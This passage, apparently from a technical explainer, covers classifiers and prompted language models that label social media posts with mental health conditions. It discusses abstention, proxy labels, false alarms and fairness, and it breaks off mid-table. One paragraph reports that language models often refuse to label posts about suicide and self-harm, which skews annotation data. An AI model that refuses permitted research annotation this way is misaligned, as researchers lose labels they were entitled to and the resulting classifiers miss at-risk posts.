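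OpenMax can in principle distinguish posts A and B because it uses the logits before softmax discards their overall level. But it relies on unfamiliar text landing far from every class, which training does not ensure. Yang and colleagues' experiment with research abstracts showed how little the level of the logits can reveal. A bereaved person's post may also land in the middle of the depression posts, and its distance from the classes would then not mark it as unfamiliar.

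Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) tested both confidence and distance on mental health text in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. They fine-tuned a biomedical version of RoBERTa on five datasets for detecting depression or anxiety, let it abstain on up to half of the texts, and measured how well each score picked out its mistakes. In the table, 0 means no better than abstaining at random and 1 means perfect. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's numerical representation is from the nearest class average, allowing for how widely the training texts spread in each direction. The hybrid, HUQ2-DDU, combines softmax confidence with a related measure of how familiar the text is.

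| Dataset | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, essays | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| Depression, social media posts | 0.01 ± 0.19 | 0.03 ± 0.10 | 0.24 ± 0.20 |
| Anxiety, letters | 0.02 ± 0.11 | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.06 ± 0.09 |
| Anxiety, descriptions | −0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | −0.15 ± 0.25 |
| Anxiety, COVID-19 texts | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

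Softmax confidence helped detect mistakes on the depression essays but not on the social media posts. On the anxiety descriptions it was worse than chance, so the classifier tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The hybrid had the best score on the social media posts, but the spread of ±0.20 is nearly as large as the score. These tests were fairly easy, because the researchers measured mistakes on the kind of text each classifier was trained on. They did not test whether a depression classifier would abstain on unrelated text, such as posts about football.

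Some developers train the classifier to decide when to abstain, instead of adding a cut-off afterwards. This may help less than it appears to. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that, in large language models, most of the apparent benefit of this training came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. It cites a similar finding for ordinary classifiers.

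### A guarantee with conditions

Conformal prediction gives each post a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will include the correct label. The developer takes labelled posts that were not used in training and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its correct label. With 999 such posts, for the set to include the correct label at least 90% of the time, the developer sets $q$ to the 900th smallest score. A new post then gets every label whose probability is at least $1-q$.

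Suppose $q$ is 0.85, so every label with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. Post A's set contains "depression" and "anxiety". A moderator can see that the classifier did not narrow the post down to one label, and the developer might treat any set with more than one label as an abstention.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a poor one, as long as the new posts come from the same source as the 999. Posts from r/unitedkingdom and r/depression come from different sources. Post C would also get "depression" and "anxiety", and the set could never include the right answer, "none". To use the method properly on a general forum, a developer would have to add a no-condition class and have people label a random sample of that forum's posts.

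The guarantee is also an average over all posts. In Kim and colleagues' data, 3.6% of posts came from r/schizophrenia, so a procedure that never included "schizophrenia" could still be right more than 90% of the time. Coverage can differ between groups of people too. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) accounts for characteristics such as age and gender, but it uses conformal prediction to put intervals around depression scores rather than to label posts.

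### When is abstaining worth it?

All these methods leave the developer to choose a cut-off, and the right choice depends on what mistakes cost. The standard answer is Chow's rule, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper. Let $p$ be the probability that the top label is correct, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong label and $c_a$ the cost of abstaining. A correct label costs nothing. Labelling the post has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, so it is the better choice when

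$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

Suppose the classifier passes a post to a moderator when it abstains, and we count the moderator's time as 1 unit of loss and a wrong label as 10. The confidence cut-off for labelling is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. At a confidence of 0.95, labelling has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the 1 unit for review, so the classifier should label the post. At 0.51, the expected loss is 4.9, so the moderator should read it.

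The rule depends on accurate probabilities. The cheerful greeting in Rizwan and colleagues' data scored 0.998 for depressed mood, which would make the expected penalty for labelling it 0.02, but the label was wrong, so the actual penalty would be 10.

Missing a case and raising a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose that in the example above a missed post does 50 units of harm, and $p$ is now the probability that the post shows the condition. The classifier should still give the condition label only when $p$ is above 0.9. It should answer "no sign" only when $50p$ is less than 1, that is, when $p$ is below 0.02, and pass everything in between to the moderator. If 3% of posts on the forum show the condition, a post that gives no clue either way has $p = 0.03$, so the moderator would have to read it. With values like these, abstention saves little work unless the classifier is very good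 at recognising posts that don't show the condition.

### A yes-or-no answer for each condition

With a separate sigmoid output for each label, a classifier can give a post several labels or none. Posts often fit more than one label. In Atapattu and colleagues' data, 38% of posts had multiple labels, such as sadness together with suicidal thoughts.

Atapattu and colleagues used one classifier to separate relevant from irrelevant posts and a second, with six yes-or-no outputs, that reached a macro F1 of 0.77. They trained the second only on relevant posts, so it depends on the first to filter out irrelevant ones. Rizwan and colleagues' symptom classifier also depended on a separate filter. A developer could instead train the yes-or-no outputs on hard negatives, with "no" as the right answer for every condition.

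The outputs also need separate cut-offs. Only 8% of Atapattu and colleagues' relevant training posts were suicidal, and to stop the classifier from ignoring them, the team made each one count about 12 times as much as a post that wasn't. If $w$ is this weight, the ideal output for a post whose true probability is $p$ becomes

$$\frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

With $w = 12$, the output reaches 0.5 when the true probability is only about 8%. That may be a sensible threshold for alerting a moderator, but reading 0.5 as an even chance would greatly overestimate the probability.

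Vazhentsev and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they let a classifier abstain on individual diagnoses in hospital records. Withholding the least certain 10% of its answers improved F1 considerably. Withholding more made F1 drop sharply, because the probabilities for different diagnoses weren't comparable and a shared cut-off removed too many correct positive answers for some diagnoses.

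People also have to interpret the missing answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians made treatment decisions with an AI system that sometimes withheld its prediction. Withholding predictions partly protected the clinicians from the system's errors, but they also missed more conditions than they did without any AI, possibly because they took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. A moderator who sees "anxiety: yes" next to a blank for "suicidal" could easily make the same mistake.

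## Do large language models avoid the problem?

Large language models can avoid the forced choice because they can answer "none" without training on labelled examples of posts that show no condition. They have already learned from a wide range of text, including text unrelated to mental health, so the lack of such examples matters much less. But the prompt still has to include "none" as an option, and the model has to choose it for the right posts. How often it does so depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

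### A classifier written as a request

To label posts this way, a developer writes a prompt, which is a set of instructions with the post attached. The prompt usually states the task, lists the allowed labels and fixes the format of the reply. It may also ask for a short reason. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Which condition does this post show? Reply with exactly one of: depression, anxiety, PTSD, bipolar disorder. |
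| Prompt 2 | Does this post show signs of depression, anxiety, PTSD or bipolar disorder in its writer? Reply with one of these, with "none" if the text shows no sign of any of them, or with "unknown" if you can't tell. |

Suppose the post is "Third night of packing boxes. Can't sleep, back is killing me, keys on Friday!" A model that follows Prompt 1 has to name a condition, perhaps "anxiety", while Prompt 2 allows it to answer "none".

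A model might ignore Prompt 1 and reply that no condition fits, but a developer can rule this out by reading only the probabilities of the listed labels. Kapizov and Kumar, in *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Mental Health Text Classification*, did this with a small model that they had fine-tuned on SWMH's five forum names. For a label $y$ made of $m$ tokens, they averaged the log-probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

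$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<t})$$

They then applied softmax to only the scores of the listed labels. If the list leaves out "none", the output won't show a high probability for that answer even if the model gave it one, as happened with post C.

Some posts remain hard to label even with a "none" option. Islam and colleagues told their models to choose the closest category or answer "none" if a post showed no sign of a mental health problem, and to answer "Unknown" if they couldn't classify it confidently. Under these rules, a post from someone whose father has just died could reasonably be labeled "depression", "none" or "Unknown".

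### Why the fine-tuned model scored higher

Islam and colleagues compared three prompted models with their fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same test posts. The table shows macro F1 when the prompt contained no labelled examples.

| Model | Six classes | Five classes, without stress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.839 | 0.870 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek | 0.579 | 0.694 | +0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.562 | 0.692 | +0.130 |
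| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.662 | +0.101 |

Adding three examples of each class to the prompt changed these scores by about 0.01 at most.

The gap does not measure clinical error, because many of the correct answers are forum names. Someone who was both depressed and suicidal could have posted in r/depression or r/SuicideWatch, and a prompted model has no way to determine which. The fine-tuned model could also learn the quirks of each data source. Many of the stress examples, for instance, are short sentences in the style of text messages. The median stress example has 26 words, compared with 119 for depression, so length alone is a useful clue. Removing the stress class helped the prompted models three to four times as much as it helped RoBERTa.

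Excluding stress, a gap of about 0.2 remains, and some of it may come from real misreadings. The published scores for the prompted models are averages over all the classes, so they don't show how often a model labeled a neutral post with a condition.

Kapizov and Kumar found a much smaller gap on SWMH. On 200 test posts, their fine-tuned model was 66% accurate, compared with 63% for GPT-4o and 62.5% for GPT-4o mini, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. On Dreaddit, where human readers had labelled posts as stressed or not, the fine-tuned model was 80% accurate, compared with 67.5% and 65%. Forum names can't explain that result. A likelier explanation is that "stressed" has no sharp boundary, and the fine-tuned model had been trained on 2,554 examples of how Dreaddit's readers applied the label.

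### Annotators that rarely answer "none"

Some developers use large language models to produce training labels for smaller classifiers. Aggarwal, Thukral and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Mental Health*, tried this with 5,000 posts from r/mentalhealth and r/depression. They first used three models to filter out posts unrelated to mental health. The models then labelled the remaining posts with any of nine conditions, as did a simple program that searched for words from a dictionary for each condition.

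| Annotator | Share labelled "None" |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | 51% |
| Llama3 | 11% |
| MentaLLaMA | under 1% |
| Samantha-Mistral | under 1% |

The dictionary's share is probably too high, because people can describe depression without using any of the listed words. But a share under 1% is hard to believe, even after the first filter, since about a quarter of the posts in Atapattu and colleagues' mental health groups were themselves irrelevant. The three models also rated between 81% and 97% of posts as "severe", and Samantha-Mistral rated none as "mild".

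Llama3's "None" label is misleading for a different reason. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it mostly covered posts about suicide and self-harm, which were not among the nine conditions. They also note that language models often refuse to produce output on these subjects. A developer who used these labels as examples of "no condition" would train a classifier to miss some of the most worrying posts.

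The team then fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa on each annotator's labels and reported scores after excluding the "None" labels. With Llama3's labels, F1 was 0.88. Suppose Llama3 had labelled 110 of 1,000 posts "None". A classifier that gave a condition to all 110 would get the same score as one that gave a condition to none of them, because those posts don't count. The score therefore doesn't show how often the classifier gives a condition to posts labelled "None", which is the error a no-condition class is meant to prevent.

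### Too many diagnoses or too few?

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply the diagnostic rules in DSM-5. It encodes the rules for 23 disorders with a psychiatrist's help and uses language models to turn them into 24,750 invented cases, each with four possible answers. In some cases the evidence fits two disorders and both answers are correct, while in others a further detail rules one out.

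Open models, which anyone can download, often over-diagnosed, failing to rule out the second disorder. Qwen 3 8B answered 55% of the two-disorder cases correctly but only 3% of the cases with one right answer. Proprietary models tended to under-diagnose, settling on one disorder too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall score at 63%, answered 75% of the cases with one right answer correctly but only 15% of the two-disorder cases.

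Those terms are narrower here than in ordinary use, because every invented patient has a disorder and every answer option names one. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would diagnose a disorder in a healthy person. One group of cases consists of fragmentary first-person accounts written to fall below the diagnostic thresholds, but the correct answer is still a disorder. GPT-5.1 scored 90% on these. A careful clinician might prefer to say that the account isn't enough for a diagnosis, but the benchmark doesn't offer that answer.

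*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) included people without a disorder. Its 555 adult participants had undergone a structured diagnostic interview and, in a separate conversation, had talked about stressful events without being asked about symptoms. Five models classified transcripts of that conversation as "yes" or "no" for one condition at a time.

GPT-4o mini was only 49% accurate for anxiety disorders, which 27% of the participants had. Even if it missed every case, that would account for only 27 of its 51 errors per 100 people. The other 24 would be false positives among the 73 people without an anxiety disorder, so its false-positive rate was at least about 33%.

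GPT-4.1 mini had the highest accuracy for depression, at 86%, but always answering "no" would have been 85% accurate. When it missed anxiety or PTSD, its explanations often mentioned symptoms. For missed anxiety cases, they also more often mentioned coping, support from others or an ability to carry on with daily life. Zhu and colleagues warn that such explanations don't show how a model reached its answer. Still, the pattern is worrying for social media, where someone may mention panic attacks and a supportive husband in the same post.

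Allowing a model to answer "healthy" can also lead to missed cases. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), a test of personality disorder diagnosis from first-person accounts, GPT-4o wrongly answered "healthy" ten times, and versions of GPT-5 did so two or three times each.

### Posts from ordinary forums

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, come closest to testing the models on ordinary posts. They had people rate the writer's distress as none, mild, or moderate or worse in 1,198 posts from six forums that are not mainly about mental health, such as r/AskMen and r/daddit. The reference rating combined the judgements of people from the group each forum was for, such as fathers for r/daddit. The table shows how often ratings from other readers and the models differed from the reference rating.

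| Rater | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the group | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3 | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3 | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

The three open models, Olmo-3, Ministral-3 and Qwen3, all rated distress too high more often than too low. On posts with no distress or only mild distress, they matched the reference 31% to 44% of the time. GPT-5's errors were balanced overall, but it also tended to overrate these milder posts, and giving it more time to reason didn't help. When Claude Opus 4 erred, it mostly rated distress too low.

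Most of the posts had been selected because they seemed to express distress or ask for support. On 240 posts drawn without that selection, the models overrated distress less often, but the open models and Gemini still overrated it more often than they underrated it. These figures are also only an indirect guide to how often a model would wrongly answer "anxiety", because a person can be distressed without having a mental health condition. A father kept awake by a teething baby, for example, may be mildly distressed but healthy.

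Newer models have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which all date from 2025. These three erred in different ways, so we can't predict from their results which way a newer model will err. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly too cautious on Rizwan and colleagues' human-reviewed tweets, but a classifier had already flagged many of those tweets. A platform would need the false-positive rate on a random sample of its own posts, and neither study reports one for a model released in 2026.

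### Small changes to the prompt

Developers can see and adjust the cut-off of a fine-tuned classifier, but a prompted model's cut-off is implicit in the wording of its prompt. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 versions of a depression rater, and ran them all on 189 interviews with people who had completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. On the questionnaire, 30% of these people scored above the usual threshold. The different versions flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of them.

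Even models that ranked people by severity almost equally well flagged very different numbers of people. Lin compared typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, whose AUCs were 0.81 and 0.80. The figures below are per 100 people, of whom 30 were above the questionnaire's threshold.

| Model | Flagged | Above threshold but missed | Flagged but below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 14 | 8 |
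| Mistral 7B | 80 | 1 | 51 |

Qwen's false-positive rate was about 11% (8 of 70), and Mistral's was about 73%. On average, 35% of the versions with an AUC of at least 0.70 flagged any given person who had reported few or no symptoms.

Telling the models to count a symptom only if the person explicitly reported it lowered the typical share flagged by 27 percentage points. This instruction is sensible, and it changes what the model is asked to judge. But reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically moved the share by 21 points without changing the question.

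Asking a model to act as a clinician has less predictable effects. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) reports that models often mistook ordinary difficulties for symptoms of mental illness, particularly when told to play a therapist. In Lin's tests, telling a model it was an experienced psychiatrist typically changed only 7% of decisions. Lin's models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first, so the best current models may be less sensitive to such instructions.

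Clear definitions seem to help. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) asked models to sort 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch into four levels of risk. A prompt that defined each level in clinical terms reached a macro F1 of 0.562, compared with 0.395 for OpenAI's moderation tool, which tended to choose the most severe level. However, the psychiatrist who wrote the prompt also labelled all the posts, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with one person's judgement. Because every post came from r/SuicideWatch, the comparison does not measure false alarms on ordinary text.

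### Labelling without training data

Kim and colleagues collected more than 600,000 posts to train classifiers for six conditions. With a prompted model, anyone can look for another condition by naming it, even if nobody has assembled a dataset for it. This is useful where labelled posts are scarce, and *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used prompting to look for suicidal thoughts in such settings. Prompting also lets a landlord or a jealous partner with no technical skill ask whether someone's posts show borderline personality disorder.

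Someone who only writes a prompt has no labelled posts to test it on, so they may never find out how often the answers are wrong. Lin used questionnaire results from 40 people as labels to reset each version's cut-off. This raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%, though two versions still disagreed about one person in five.

That repair would be harder on a general forum. About 12 of every 40 people in Lin's interviews were above the threshold. But if 3% of a forum's posts show a condition, a random sample of 40 posts will contain about one of them on average, and about 30% of such samples will contain none (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). To get 30 true cases, someone would have to read and label about 1,000 posts.

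## Does a positive label mean that the writer has the condition?

A positive label is usually only weak evidence that the writer has the condition. Most reported scores measure how often a classifier's labels agree with the forum where a post appeared, the writer's stated diagnosis or readers' impressions. To find out whether the labels match writers' health, researchers have to test the classifier on posts by people whom clinicians have assessed. Few have done this, because patients are hard to recruit and many keep their accounts private.

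### Classifiers tested on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained three classifiers to recognise Twitter users with schizophrenia, each with a different proxy label for the condition. The first label was following a schizophrenia support organisation's account. The second was a stated diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read each stated diagnosis along with the ten posts before and after it, and the team kept only the people whose statements seemed genuine. For comparison, the team used random accounts with similar numbers of posts and followers, excluding anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia.

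The team also recruited 88 patients with schizophrenia, diagnosed using structured clinical interviews, and 55 healthy people. All of them provided their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a fourth classifier on about 80% of this group and tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and nine healthy people.

| Training label | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on the clinical test group | Patients found, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
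|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Stated diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Stated diagnosis, checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The classifier that scored best on the kind of data it was trained on did worst on patients. All three proxy-trained classifiers were less accurate than a program that always answered "schizophrenia", which would have been correct for 20 of the 29 people.

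These simple classifiers counted words and phrases. A pretrained encoder might have made better use of the text, but it would have learned from the same labels.

The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because the test group had only nine healthy people, which gives an AUC near 0.5 a margin of error of about 0.2. The platforms also differed, since the proxy-trained classifiers learned from Twitter and 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues compared the language on the two platforms, on a scale where 1 means identical, got 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people, and treated the language as equivalent. Yet when they used a similar measure to compare the followers' tweets with the patients' posts, they got 0.91 and counted that as the largest gap among the three proxies.

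The mix of platforms could have helped the classifier trained on clinical diagnoses. About 83% of the patients gave Facebook archives, compared with 58% of the healthy people, so signs that a post came from Facebook would have been a useful clue that its writer was a patient.

Even so, the table is a serious warning about proxy labels. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, De Choudhury (2025) looks back on the study, which she co-wrote, and blames the field's reliance on behavioural proxies and its eagerness to build ever larger models. As a partial remedy, Shani and Stade suggest that researchers who use a proxy also collect an established clinical measure from at least some participants and check that the two agree.

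### Recognising talk about illness

An AUC of 0.20 is much worse than guessing. It means the classifier usually scored healthy people above patients, so it must have learned something more common among the healthy.

The classifier's word weights suggest that it was detecting discussion of mental health. "Mental health", "help", "illness" and "stigma" all pushed its score towards schizophrenia. Followers of a support organisation include charities, clinicians, campaigners and relatives, who often write about these subjects. The comparison users had never mentioned schizophrenia, so the classifier could separate the two groups largely by topic.

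The patients rarely wrote about mental illness. Some swore a lot, which the classifier had learned to treat as a sign of not having schizophrenia. It also flagged a healthy person who wrote about being "mentally ill" for using a phone in day mode. The classifier trained on checked diagnoses had learned how people write when they open up about schizophrenia, so it missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies instead.

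Many developers therefore delete posts that mention mental health before training. This removes the most obvious clue, but others may remain. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, examined a well-known Twitter dataset of people with a stated depression diagnosis. The depression group had unusually many fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the comparison group had unusually many daily horoscopes. Fans do discuss the mental health of young celebrities, so the link isn't entirely random. But a classifier that uses "Harry" as a sign of depression will flag many teenagers who aren't depressed.

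A model can even predict a proxy without using any words. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied 6,337 people found in general forums, such as those for cooking and travel. Of these, 12.1% went on to post in one of ten mental health forums. The team used only earlier posts to predict who would do so, and measured how often a model ranked someone who did above someone who did not.

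A model that used only activity, such as how often people posted and in how many forums, ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. A model that used their words scored 76%, and one that used both reached 82%. This result arises at least partly because someone who posts in fifty forums is more likely to post in any given forum, including r/ADHD, whatever their health. Ahmed and colleagues call the outcome help-seeking and make no clinical claim about individuals. If a developer renamed the same outcome "has a mental health condition", the score would look like evidence that the model can diagnose people.

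### Posts compared with medical records

Posts can still contain information about health. For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues asked patients at a city hospital's emergency department for access to their Facebook posts and medical records. They analysed 683 patients, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. They chose about five patients without a diagnosis for each patient with one, so that prevalence in the sample, about 17%, would be close to their estimate for the wider population.

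The team used only posts written before the first recorded diagnosis, and posts from the same period for the comparison patients. The classifier therefore couldn't rely on patients' posts about their new diagnosis or treatment. Its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for demographic information alone.

Accuracy improved as the diagnosis came closer. Among the 307 people who had written enough in every period, the AUC was 0.62 for posts written between nine and three months before the diagnosis and 0.72 for posts from the last six months before it. This trend is encouraging because posts that reflect a developing illness should become more informative over time, whereas a lasting trait such as musical taste should predict depression about equally well in every period.

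People who later received a diagnosis wrote more about crying and loneliness and used "I", "me" and "my" more often, which makes clinical sense. However, the topic most strongly linked to a later diagnosis consisted of words such as "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that people with depression visit emergency departments more often. Doctors also have more chances to record depression in people they see often, so the classifier may succeed partly by recognising people with physical illnesses.

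The team compared the classifier with standard screening questionnaires, using an earlier study of 1,551 elderly people, and found that both agreed with medical records about equally well. But doctors often miss depression, and this comparison counts a questionnaire as wrong when it correctly identifies a case that a doctor missed. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier can detect depression from Facebook posts as well as a questionnaire can.

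Other studies with clinical records also found a signal. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* covers 999 consenting patients and 21 groups of conditions. Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of them, and did particularly well for depression, anxiety, psychoses and diabetes. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* compared healthy volunteers with people who had a mood disorder or a schizophrenia spectrum disorder. Classifiers could distinguish the groups using Facebook activity from more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric hospital stay. The diagnoses were clinically confirmed, but separating patients from volunteers chosen for their good health is easier than finding patients among everyone else.

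Social media language predicts the severity of someone's symptoms only modestly. In *Head versus heart*, predictions from Facebook language had a correlation of 0.31 with depression scores, which accounts for about 10% of the variance. Predictions from age and gender alone had a correlation of 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and adding age and gender to the language hardly improved the predictions. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites another study of Facebook posts that found a correlation of 0.39, or 15% of the variance. It contrasts such posts with written answers to direct questions about mood, which are a more promising source because the person is writing about the subject.

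### Do classifiers work on other platforms?

Eichstaedt and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on patients of the same hospital. To be useful elsewhere, such a classifier would need to work on people it hadn't learned from, often on another platform.

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers on several platforms and found that accuracy dropped substantially when a classifier was moved from one platform to another. They also found confounding factors that can make a classifier look better than it is. For example, if most of the depressed users' posts come from the month of an awards show and most of the other users' posts come from later, a classifier can score well by recognising the nominees, which won't help it on posts from other months.

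Changing platforms can affect a classifier less when the people stay the same. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) compared people's Facebook posts with their own text messages. They shared more opinions on Facebook and made more small talk by text, but the models gave similar estimates of their mental health from both. Some of the performance loss in other studies may therefore come from changes in the users or the labels. Similar estimates can still be wrong, because two samples of one person's writing can cause the same classifier error.

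A classifier can also transfer between platforms by recognising talk about illness. Ang and Venkatachala (2023), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning to Categorize Various Mental Illness Using Social Media*, trained classifiers on Twitter and tested them on Reddit, then did the reverse, and report success both ways. But they took the posts on both platforms from communities devoted to particular conditions. Their Reddit data came from 248,537 people, the same number as in Kim and colleagues' seven forums, so it is probably the same collection. People discuss bipolar disorder in much the same terms on either site. A classifier could learn those terms, transfer well, and still miss a patient who posts only about travel.

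Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, tried to prevent classifiers from relying on such clues. They tied the classifier's answer to the symptoms in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, more strictly in some versions than in others. When they trained on one social media dataset and tested on another, this approach worked substantially better than a standard BERT classifier.

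The improvement makes sense because a standard classifier can use any word that separates its training groups, including a singer's name, while one that has to find evidence of poor sleep or loss of interest is less likely to rely on the name. It still has to recognise the symptoms correctly, however, and Rizwan and colleagues' symptom classifier mistook a remark about 11am for a sign of a sleep problem. Nguyen and colleagues' three datasets all came from social media, so their results show better transfer between such datasets but not how well the approach would work on diagnosed patients. According to Shani and Stade, the PHQ-9 questionnaire itself raises many false alarms in specialist mental health clinics, because its designers intended it for general practice.

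### How long does a diagnosis stay relevant?

Someone who tweeted about a depression diagnosis in 2014 may have recovered by 2020, but many datasets treat the label as permanent. Harrigian and Dredze collected newer posts from the Twitter users in their dataset. They divided the posts into three periods, trained a classifier on some users' posts from one period, and tested it on other users' posts from each period. The table shows the AUCs.

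| Training period | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When the training and test posts came from the same period, the classifier did best in the years around the disclosure and slightly worse in later years. A classifier trained on older posts also did about as well on new posts as one trained on new posts, which helps anyone who can't collect new data.

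It is less clear what the classifier was detecting. Depression often returns, so many of these people may have been depressed again in later years. The classifier may also have detected a lasting difference, such as personality, between people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter and people who don't. Harrigian and Dredze found further evidence of personality-related bias, but the scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Another weakness of their data is that they could match 444 of the 477 users with depression to their newer posts but only 172 of the 872 comparison users, for reasons they don't fully understand.

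One recommendation is that researchers record the date of each diagnosis. Without the date, a correct label may mean only that the writer was depressed at some point.

### Differences between groups

A classifier's overall score can hide large differences between demographic groups. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained depression classifiers on two Twitter datasets, one with 950 users and one with 2,800. Half the users in each had stated a diagnosis. In the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.77 for White women but 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger one, it was 0.83 for White men but 0.45 for men of colour.

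However, the pattern is not consistent. Women of colour had the highest F1 of any group in the larger dataset, at 0.91, and men of colour scored 0.76 in the smaller one. The groups were probably too small for stable results. The researchers had to combine Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category, and the smaller dataset's training data contained no Hispanic men at all. Nobody had recorded the users' race, so the team estimated it from their tweets with a program that was about 82% accurate, and kept only the users with the highest-confidence estimates.

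When the team trained on equal numbers from each group in the larger dataset, the score for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. The gap between White men and men of colour shrank from 0.38 to 0.20, mostly because the score for White men fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

One reason may be that the groups express depression differently. Frequent use of "I" was among the clearest signs of later depression in Eichstaedt and colleagues' study. In the smaller Twitter dataset, Aguirre and colleagues found no difference in the use of "I" between people of colour with and without a stated diagnosis. In the larger one, they found none among men of colour. A classifier that has learned to rely on "I" from mostly White users will have less useful evidence for classifying everyone else.

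The celebrity clues also affected groups unequally. In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) sorted the vocabulary of the same datasets into topics and checked which topics appeared among misclassified users. In the larger dataset, a topic about the boy band One Direction was more common in the depression group. Misclassified users accounted for 95% of this topic's use among men of colour, but only 9% among White women.

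A low F1 score doesn't show whether the classifier is missing cases, raising false alarms, or both. If it misses more cases in one group, fewer people in that group will be offered help. If it raises more false alarms in that group, more people will be wrongly labeled as having the condition. A service would need recall and precision for each group, which requires enough people from each group in the test data.

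### Why rare conditions produce mostly false alarms

Even a classifier that works equally well for everyone can be wrong about most of the people it labels positive. In *MindSET*, Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) collected posts by Reddit users with a stated diagnosis of one of seven conditions and by comparison users. Their best depression classifier, a bag-of-words model, had a precision of 88% and a recall of 83%. The test data contained equal numbers of people with and without a stated diagnosis, which is true of almost no real population.

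To predict precision elsewhere, we need the classifier's specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unlabelled. Let $s$ be the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. With two groups of equal size, precision is $s/(s+f)$, so

$$f = s \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} = 0.83 \times \frac{0.12}{0.88} \approx 0.113$$

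The specificity is therefore about 89%. If $\pi$ is the prevalence in another population and the classifier's error rates stay the same, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With a prevalence of 5%, this gives 0.0415 / (0.0415 + 0.1075), or 28%. The table applies the formula to 10,000 people. Aguirre and colleagues cite the 8.1% used in the table as an estimate of the share of American adults who have major depression at any given time.

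| Prevalence | People with the condition | Correctly labelled | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
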